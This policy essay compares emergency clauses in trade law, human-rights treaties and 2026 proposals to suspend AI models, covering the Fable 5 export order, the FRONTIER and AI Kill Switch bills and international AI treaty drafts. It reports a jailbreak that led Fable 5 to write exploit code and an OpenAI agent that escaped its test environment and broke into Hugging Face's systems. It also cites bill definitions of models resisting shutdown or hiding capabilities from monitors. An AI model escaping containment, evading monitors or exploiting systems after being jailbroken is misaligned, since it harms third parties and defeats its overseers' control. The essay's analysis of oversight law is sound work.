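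For decades governments rarely tested the limits. The panel's survey of past uses found that most concerned armed conflict or an acute international crisis. But Sweden cited the article in 1975 to restrict shoe imports, and Nicaragua taxed goods from Honduras and Colombia in 1999 over a maritime boundary. Brazil also restricted imports of lithium compounds on the grounds that some have nuclear uses. In 2004 the United States called that explanation "tenuous" and suspected protectionism.

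A likely reason for this restraint is that any government that used the article to protect an industry would have given its trading partners the same excuse. Fear of losing a case cannot explain most of the restraint, because until 1989 a government could block the creation of a panel to hear a complaint against it.

### Russia – Traffic in Transit

In 2016 Russia required Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to travel through Belarus, and it banned some of them from crossing Russia at all. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia invoked the emergency clause of GATT Article XXI and argued that this ended the WTO panel's authority over the dispute. The United States, a third party in the dispute, also argued that the panel could make no findings.

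The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three headings limit a member's discretion, and that they would have no function if the member also decided whether they applied. A member's obligations would then depend on nothing but its own will. The panel divided the questions as follows:

1. The panel decides whether an emergency existed and whether the member acted during it. An emergency means armed conflict, the threat of it, or serious tension or instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not count.
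2. The member defines its essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
3. The panel checks whether the measures could plausibly protect those interests.
4. The member alone decides whether the measures are necessary.

Russia was reluctant to name the emergency. It described a "hypothetical" neighbour that had lost control of its border, then pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's trade reports about the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel accepted this as only just sufficient, because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict. Russia won the case.

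The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. The ruling lets a state rely on a crisis it created, as Russia did after annexing Crimea, although a trade panel has good reason not to rule on who started a war.

The plausibility test is lenient, but a state can fail it. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar. It still found no plausible link between that emergency and the Saudi authorities' failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari company's sports coverage.

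### The American tariffs

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. Nine WTO members brought complaints, and on 9 December 2022 panels ruled for four of them, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. As the advocacy group Third World Network reported, the panels did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency in international relations.

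The US trade representative's office (USTR 2022) answered the same day that the WTO has no authority to review questions of national security. The government then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members and could not hear the case. According to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, this put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so the tariffs could stay.

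The Appellate Body had no members because the United States was blocking appointments, which require consensus. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that it did so for the hundredth time in September 2026. The blockade began over other objections to the Appellate Body's rulings, but it also prevents appeals in security cases from being heard. None of the other five complaints produced a ruling against the tariffs either. Japan's trade ministry, METI, records that Canada, Mexico and India settled, the European Union moved to arbitration, which both sides immediately suspended, and the panel in Russia's case had issued no report.

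In April 2025 the United States invoked the security exception again, this time for tariffs on goods from almost every country, according to Third World Network. Inside Trade's *U.S. accepts China's request for WTO talks on 'reciprocal' duties* (2025) reports that the United States agreed to hold talks with China while defending the tariffs as security measures. The trade deficit behind these tariffs would be hard to fit into the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency, but it was the US Supreme Court that ended them, under an American statute.

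The United States now wants WTO members to settle the question in its favour. USTR (2025) called for a shared understanding that would stop panels from second-guessing security decisions. Its *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) asked for a binding interpretation of Article XXI, under which a panel would only note that a member had invoked the article. The United States argues that no government will withdraw a measure it believes its security requires, so litigation is futile and damages the WTO.

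That is probably true of a country at war, but it is less convincing for tariffs on steel from Norway, a military ally. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, also argues that the text does not support the American reading. Under the proposal, any member could free itself from any trade obligation by citing the security exception. The ministerial conference that month achieved little, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform Post MC14* (2026). Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that members decided nothing on the reform proposals in October either.

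### The safeguards agreement

WTO members can also restrict imports to protect an industry, but the Agreement on Safeguards sets much stricter conditions for this. The government must first hold a public investigation and find that a surge of imports is causing or threatening serious injury to the industry. The restriction can last up to four years, or eight with an extension, and the government must loosen it gradually. It usually can't restrict the same product again until as much time has passed as the restriction lasted, with a minimum of two years.

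A government that imposes a safeguard is also expected to offer exporting countries compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides cannot agree, the exporting countries may withdraw concessions of equal value, though often only after three years. Governments still use safeguards despite these conditions. WTO (2026) reports that its safeguards committee reviewed actions on 39 products in October and noted that members were using safeguards more.

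A government can avoid the consequences of a safeguard by calling its tariffs a security measure. Turkey treated the American metal tariffs as safeguards and retaliated. In December 2023 a WTO panel ruled that Turkey had broken the rules, because the safeguards agreement did not apply to tariffs the United States had imposed for security reasons (Trade Law Daily, *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global*, 2023). A year earlier, other panels had found that the same tariffs did not qualify for the security exception. Under these rulings, a tariff can fail the conditions of Article XXI and still avoid the consequences of a safeguard.

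### Derogation from human rights treaties

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, allows derogation in a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation". The government must proclaim the emergency officially. Its measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. The government must immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them when the suspension ends. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar.

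Neither treaty permits torture, slavery or punishment under retroactive criminal law. The Covenant also forbids states to suspend freedom of thought and religion. But a government can suspend free speech, assembly, personal liberty and the right to vote. The American Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, forbids states to suspend the right to take part in government.

The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, cannot issue binding judgments. The European Court of Human Rights can, but it gives governments wide discretion to decide whether an emergency exists. The clearest refusal to defer to a government came in 1969, when the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, rejected the Greek military government's claim that a Communist threat had justified its emergency.

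European judges examine emergency measures more closely than the claim that an emergency exists. After September 2001, Britain derogated to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that an emergency existed but found the detentions disproportionate, partly because British suspects who posed a similar threat stayed free. The European court agreed in 2009. WTO panels do almost the reverse, examining closely whether an emergency exists but letting the government decide whether its measures are necessary.

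Neither the European Convention on Human Rights nor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits how long a derogation may last. A British derogation over Northern Ireland lasted from 1988 to 2001. Israel gave notice in 1991 that it was derogating from the Covenant's article on detention, and that derogation was still in force more than thirty years later.

### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

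On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup in which about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July and the next day notified the Council of Europe of a derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights. That notice did not list the rights affected, but the notice to the United Nations listed thirteen articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including those on fair trial, the humane treatment of prisoners and the right to vote.

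Few people doubted that Turkey faced an emergency in July 2016. But parliament extended the state of emergency seven times, until July 2018, and the government used it against many people besides the coup plotters. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and closed well over a hundred media outlets. Two members of the Constitutional Court were among the judges arrested. In October 2016 the remaining members held that they had no power to review emergency decrees.

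In January 2017 Turkey's parliament approved constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave its powers to the president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The amendments received 339 votes, and 330 of the 550 members had to vote yes to send them to a referendum. Jailed opposition members could not have changed that result by voting no, because their absence had the same effect. The arrests mattered more in the referendum campaign, which Selahattin Demirtaş, a leader of the main pro-Kurdish party, spent in prison. Governors also restricted public meetings, and an emergency decree ended penalties for private broadcasters whose campaign coverage was one-sided.

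Turkish voters approved the amendments on 16 April 2017 with 51.4%. The margin was so narrow that the emergency may have decided the outcome, although nobody can prove it. One amendment lets the president declare an emergency alone, which he and the cabinet previously did together. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had warned against holding the vote during the emergency. Poland's constitution forbids constitutional amendments during an emergency, but neither treaty's derogation clause contains such a ban.

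The European court reacted slowly. In June 2017 it told a dismissed teacher to apply first to a new Turkish commission, which had not yet begun taking cases. The commission eventually received about 127,000 applications and accepted about 18,000. The court's first judgments on the detention of journalists after the coup came in March 2018, eleven months after the referendum. The court accepted that there had been an emergency but ruled that the detentions were not strictly required. In December 2020 it found that Turkey had kept Demirtaş in jail through the referendum and a presidential election to stifle political debate. It called for his immediate release, but Turkey kept him in prison.

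The court had reason to let national remedies work first, since it could not have heard tens of thousands of cases. But a ruling years later could not undo the referendum. Some of the measures also outlasted the derogation. When the emergency ended in July 2018, parliament put several emergency powers, including the power to dismiss officials, into ordinary law for three more years.

### Which states derogate

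The political scientists Emilie Hafner-Burton and Christopher Fariss and the lawyer Laurence Helfer studied derogations between 1976 and 2007 in *Emergency and Escape* (2011). They found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to derogate. They argue that such governments expect voters and judges to challenge them, and that a formal notice helps show that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. A government that faces no such challenge gains little from giving notice and can violate the treaty without it.

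In a 2013 study, the social scientist Eric Neumayer found that abuses rose during derogations in autocracies, including abuses of rights that no state may suspend, but he found no such increase in democracies. Courts and voters may restrain democracies whether or not they give notice of a derogation, so the finding doesn't show that notice restrains them. It suggests, however, that the number of derogations is a poor measure of abuse. During the pandemic, ten parties to the European Convention on Human Rights derogated, but Hungary did not, although its government was ruling by decree.

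### The designs compared

| | Article XXI | Safeguards agreement | European Convention, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War or international emergency, arms, nuclear materials | Import surge that threatens serious injury | War or emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| Reviewer | WTO panel, whose authority the United States denies | National investigators, then a WTO panel | National courts, then the European court |
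| Cost of use | None in the text | Compensation or retaliation | Notice, and court review of each measure |
| Longest duration | No limit | Usually eight years, then a waiting period | No fixed limit |

The safeguards agreement is closest to the escape-clause model, in which a government must give something up to use a clause, which discourages false claims. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed something similar for security measures, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026). Each government would still judge its own security, but a country harmed by the measure could claim "rebalancing", either through compensation or through a matching withdrawal of trade benefits. The March 2026 proposal did not mention this remedy.

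Rebalancing would spare a panel from deciding whether an emergency was real, but honest governments would owe compensation or face retaliation just as dishonest ones would. Ukraine, which banned trade with Russia after the 2022 invasion, could have owed Russia compensation. A treaty could exempt countries under armed attack, but someone would then have to decide which countries qualified. Retaliation also hurts a large economy much less than a small one.

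Penalizing a state for invoking an exception would be harder under human rights agreements than under trade agreements. Foreign exporters who lose money when a government raises tariffs press their own governments to respond. Other states lose little when a government jails its opponents, and they cannot sensibly retaliate by mistreating their own citizens. The victims have to bring most of the cases themselves, often from prison.

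A measure with a fixed end date expires without any state having to bring a complaint. The 10% import surcharge that replaced the American emergency tariffs ended on 24 July 2026, about when its 150-day limit ran out. WTO (2026) reports that the committee reviewing the surcharge under a different exception, for balance-of-payments problems, did not conclude its consultations until October.

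## Emergency orders against AI models in the United States in 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government cited national security, as it had for its steel tariffs, but relied on export control law, which does not require the president to declare a national emergency.

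The following month, members of Congress introduced two bills that would create emergency powers specifically for AI. The more detailed one, the FRONTIER Act, would make every order expire and require the government to give reasons. But it would let one cabinet member renew an order indefinitely without a vote in Congress.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Both were versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

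According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could reproduce the exploit, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if its results are right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

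The order ended through negotiation. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised the government early access to future models, advance copies of its threat reports and computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

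The commitments may well be sensible, and some extended work Anthropic already did with the government. But the company made them while its newest product was offline. An official who can suspend a model can bargain for concessions that no law requires.

### Export powers used for a new purpose

The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation lets the department require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

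Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority, and the case was still pending when the controls ended.

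In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) takes no position on whether the order was wise, but objects that even a justified order should not have depended on improvised powers that nobody designed for advanced AI, and should have given the company due process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off letters unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

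This is close to the danger that Gross and Tushnet saw in stretching a law during a crisis, which is that the new interpretation can outlast the crisis. Mayer Brown warns that if remote access to a model counts as an export, the department could apply the same reasoning to many companies that sell AI services over the internet.

### What would trigger an order under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan relied on published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits. The new bill kept these and added an emergency power in section 8. The bill had not become law by early December,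 and it will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it first.

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The power would cover a model's development, its use inside the company, and its release to customers.

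The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
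- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This is much more specific than the threat to public safety in Article 48. But the bill defines "imminent" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which doesn't require the disaster itself to be close. A Secretary could argue that a model presents such a risk today because it might help someone build a weapon in three years. The bill also sets no minimum probability.

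It is unclear whether the Fable 5 order would have met this test. Anthropic could have argued that the weapons ground did not apply because help from rival models is publicly available. But a separate exclusion for public information does not count general-purpose AI models as sources. The Secretary could use that wording to argue that rival models should not count under the weapons ground either.

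### From a provisional order to a renewal

The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, he must notify the developer and let it respond or fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. He cannot replace it with another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

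A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, he must apply them and attach the results. He must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but he appoints this new official and can act without their agreement.

Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Marcos's aim of reforming society had no such end point. The Secretary must lift an order once the stated criteria are met or the risk has gone, and must lift any part that is no longer needed. A developer can ask him to lift an order at any time, and he must answer within 14 days.

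The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point, but the bill does not limit the number of renewals.

| Stage | Longest additional period | Longest total |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | 45 days | 45 days |
| Final order | 90 days | 135 days |
| First renewal | 90 days | 225 days |
| Third renewal | 90 days each | 405 days |
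| Fifteenth renewal | 90 days each | 1,485 days |

An order can therefore last 135 days without renewal and 135 + 90n days with n renewals. An order renewed fifteen times would outlast a four-year presidential term. Congress never has to vote, so the bill has no equivalent of Ackerman's rising majorities.

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers every modified version of the model it names, and any later model that the developer trains largely on that model's outputs or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Without this rule, a company could adjust the model slightly and release it under a new name. But under the rule, a suspension could also stop work on the company's next model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

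### Hearings, courts and Congress

A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order. The Secretary must show the developer all the information he relied on and must prove that adequate evidence supports the order. He has 30 days to decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after his decision or at the 45-day limit, whichever comes first. A developer that requests a hearing one day after receiving the order therefore limits it to 38 days.

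If the Secretary never decides, the provisional order still lapses, and he cannot issue a final order. This default is well chosen because the government cannot keep its order in force by ignoring the company.

The weakness is that the Secretary, or a hearing officer he picks, judges the challenge to his own order. The Secretary also decides when an emergency begins and ends, though Rossiter thought that whoever uses emergency powers should never make those decisions. Outside auditors of the largest developers must alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but he does not have to act on a warning and can issue an order without one.

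The federal district court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, and it must set a timetable for the case within ten days of a lawsuit. Each renewal can be challenged in the same way. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order, but the court can. These are real protections, and a judge who can read the written finding is better placed to review an order than the Philippine court that reviewed martial law in Mindanao within 30 days during a battle.

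No court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days. If the Secretary had imposed them under section 8 and lifted them after a deal with the company, there would have been no final order, and no judge could have ruled on whether the evidence was adequate.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. This exception may not cover a claim by a company that accepts the law but says the Secretary used it to punish the company for its speech.

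The Secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days and report on his use of the power twice a year. He must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but he can keep a provisional order from the public. Congress could respond by changing the law, but a president who supported the order could veto the change.

### Whether section 8 replaces other powers

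Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8. A developer could go to court to stop an official who tried to get around these limits.

This blocks one of the most common ways to evade the limits in emergency clauses, which is to act under a different law with weaker safeguards, but only for orders that rest on catastrophic risk. The Fable 5 letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A future Secretary could cite only that danger and argue that section 8 did not apply. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, so a court could examine whether the stated reason was the real one, but the company would need evidence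 of the real reason.

### The Homeland Security bill

On the same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the incident that made the subject urgent. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, an agent built on them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

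The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include resisting a shutdown, hiding a capability from monitors or pursuing an unintended goal, even if nobody is hurt.

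| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90, with unlimited renewals | No end date |
| If the Secretary does not answer a challenge | The provisional order lapses | The challenge fails |
| Court review | After a final order | Available at once, for 60 days |
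| Notice to Congress | Within three days | A report, with no deadline |

Requiring an actual incident makes it harder to act on a prediction alone, much as Ackerman wanted an actual attack before a government could declare an emergency. But the government might then have to wait for harm it could have prevented. The bill's definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that it did not cover the Hugging Face attack. That argument would probably fail because the agent had left the test environment, but the drafters could easily rule it out.

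The more serious flaw is that the order has no end date. A company can challenge the order in court immediately, which is an improvement on the FRONTIER Act. But if it loses or misses the 60-day deadline, the order stays in force until the Secretary chooses to lift it. The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the incident when he issues it, but does not require him to review it later.

### California, Amodei and Sanders

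The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed on 18 November that the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The recommendations would also let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That legislation will have to specify who declares the emergency, how long a shutdown lasts and who reviews it.

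The FRONTIER Act might leave this power intact. It stops states from imposing new transparency, independent audit and incident reporting duties on developers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists a California statute among its targets. It does not mention state shutdown orders. California could therefore keep the power to shut down a model but lose much of the independent testing that would help it decide when to do so.

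Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants safety checks to begin before an emergency. On 10 June, two days before the order against his company, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would also put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

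Such rules would apply to every leading developer all the time, so an official would find it harder to single out one company with them than with an emergency order. The government would still need an emergency power, since a model can pass its tests and still turn out to be dangerous. Amodei runs one of the companies the rules would cover, so he has a stake in how strict the tests are.

On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that this had no legal effect, because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders was asking Congress to act. His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence has been in committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. If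 a president declared an emergency over AI, a simple majority in Congress could not end it over his veto.

### The case for acting fast

An AI system can do damage faster than Congress can meet. If someone steals a model's weights, no later order can recall every copy. Rep. Ted Lieu argued in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced models were already breaking into other companies' systems without permission. The power to suspend a model would be useless against such an attack if every suspension had to wait for a vote or a full trial.

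The government will also probably act in a crisis whether or not Congress has passed a suitable law. In June it used export controls against Anthropic, with an unexplained letter and no hearing. A statute allowing quick, temporary orders would have given the company more protection.

Supporters can add that the government can reverse a suspension but not a catastrophe. This is a strong argument for suspending a model for a few days, but it weakens as the costs grow. If a suspension cost a widely used model's developer and customers $50 million a day, for example, a 45-day order would cost them $2.25 billion, more than twice the property damage that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh this cost, although the bill's standard for auditors does compare a model's benefits with its risks.

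### Use against disfavoured companies

The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. Just Security notes that the designation led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company in June. Commerce did not restrict any other developer's models, although Anthropic found that several could do the same things as Fable 5.

The public evidence does not establish a political motive. Officials had received a specific report about a new and unusually capable model, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited the release of its new models to trusted partners at the government's request, so the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. But because Commerce did not publicly explain the order, outsiders could not tell whether it was justified or retaliatory.

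Section 8 would make retaliation harder by requiring written reasons and giving the company access to the evidence. A dishonest Secretary could still use a provisional order to pressure a company and lift the order before a court could review it. The threat of an order might be enough to make a company comply, as the threat of dissolution was for the Reichstag after 1930.

The bill also lets an order restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons". An official can therefore block a dangerous use without switching off a model for everyone, but a dishonest official could cut off critics while government agencies and their allies keep access. The official would still have to claim that the critics' use presented a catastrophic risk, and a court could reject that claim after the official issued a final order.

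A president could use such a power to make AI companies cooperate in an abuse, though unlike the worst emergency clauses, it would not let him close Congress or postpone an election. In South Korea, officers slowed Yoon's attack on the Assembly by refusing orders. If AI systems take over some of the work of soldiers and officials, a company may be able to slow an abuse in a similar way by refusing to supply its models for an unlawful purpose. A president could then threaten to suspend those models.

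Congress could reduce this danger without slowing the first order. It could let a court review a provisional order after a week and assign hearings to judges whom the Secretary does not appoint. For renewals, requiring a court's approval each time seems better than requiring a vote in Congress. The government would have to produce its evidence again, and the order would end if the judges were not persuaded. A vote in Congress would divide authority, but a vote on one named company could become a way to punish it.

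## Crisis provisions for an international AI settlement

The FRONTIER Act would let an official add restrictions on AI in a crisis. An international AI settlement, meaning a lasting set of binding rules on who may build and use advanced AI and how, would probably also need a power to suspend restrictions. For example, if a state outside the agreement came close to building a dangerous model, the parties might want to lift their own limits temporarily to build defences.

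The main danger of a crisis clause that tightens restrictions is concentrated power, because whoever can pause AI training can pause a rival's to protect their own lead. If a clause loosens restrictions instead, the main danger is a race. Once one party suspends its limits, the others have a reason to do the same before they fall behind.

A mistaken pause is also easier to reverse than a mistaken suspension of the limits. The paused developer loses time and money but can resume training, whereas a more powerful model trained during a suspension may be impossible to take back. It therefore makes sense to let officials tighten limits quickly for short periods, but to require evidence and broad consent before anyone loosens them. However, a pause can also work as an exemption, because an order that pauses every developer except one helps that developer just as much.

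### Emergency powers in the draft agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². A technical body under a Director-General would organise inspections. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

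The Director-General holds the main emergency power. If waiting would pose a security risk, he can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either great power can block that approval.

The weakness is that the wording lets a Director-General raise a limit for thirty days as well as lower it. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used in AI data centres, need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in thirty days, or 26 times the banned amount. As a second safeguard, American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run above the monitoring threshold, but the Director-General could raise that threshold too. Adding a few words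 would restrict the emergency power to tightening limits, though the drafters do not propose this.

Some of the draft's tightening powers have no end date. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The United States or China could veto such an order, but no other state could. Those two countries could therefore use pauses to preserve their lead in AI over everyone else.

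Scher and colleagues accept that centralising chips and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison is a good reason to accept some central authority, but not to leave a pause without an expiry date.

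The draft's most drastic emergency power is the use of force. A party with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. But that state judges the evidence itself, as the United States claims the right to do under GATT Article XXI. The Council reviews the action afterwards by consensus, so either founding member could probably block a finding against itself.

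A party can also leave the agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. If the other parties could enforce these terms, leaving would burden a party far more than using an emergency clause, as it should in Rosendorff and Milner's model.

### When limits should relax

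In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how the parties could decide that stricter limits are no longer necessary. A "relaxation condition", in Finke's terms, is an event that allows a higher limit. Such a condition is accurate if the parties meet it only when the risk has fallen, and verifiable if there is no doubt about whether they have met it.

These two qualities usually conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that is weak evidence that AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is better evidence, but the parties may never agree that there has been enough. Even a precise test can mislead. In an example Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people did so within five days.

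Finke ranks accuracy first, then national sovereignty, then verifiability. This ranking suits a planned relaxation, which the parties can discuss for years. For an emergency suspension, verifiability matters more, because a party in a hurry has the motive and the opportunity to exploit a vague condition.

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

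An agreement to limit AI stops constraining its parties when it expires, whereas the expiry of an emergency order restores the ordinary limits. Under Finke's proposal, a party that wanted to race could apparently do so just by refusing an extension. Keeping the existing limit in force during negotiations would remove that option, though it might also deter some states from signing.

### Company clauses on rivals

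AI companies have already written clauses into their safety policies that let them loosen their requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the safeguards its models need before release. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

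Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. Its conditions are stricter than those in many emergency laws, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the company has met them, overseen by a committee of its own board. The conditions also don't require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves. If several companies adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their safeguards. Each might reason that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a lot.

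The clause may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability.

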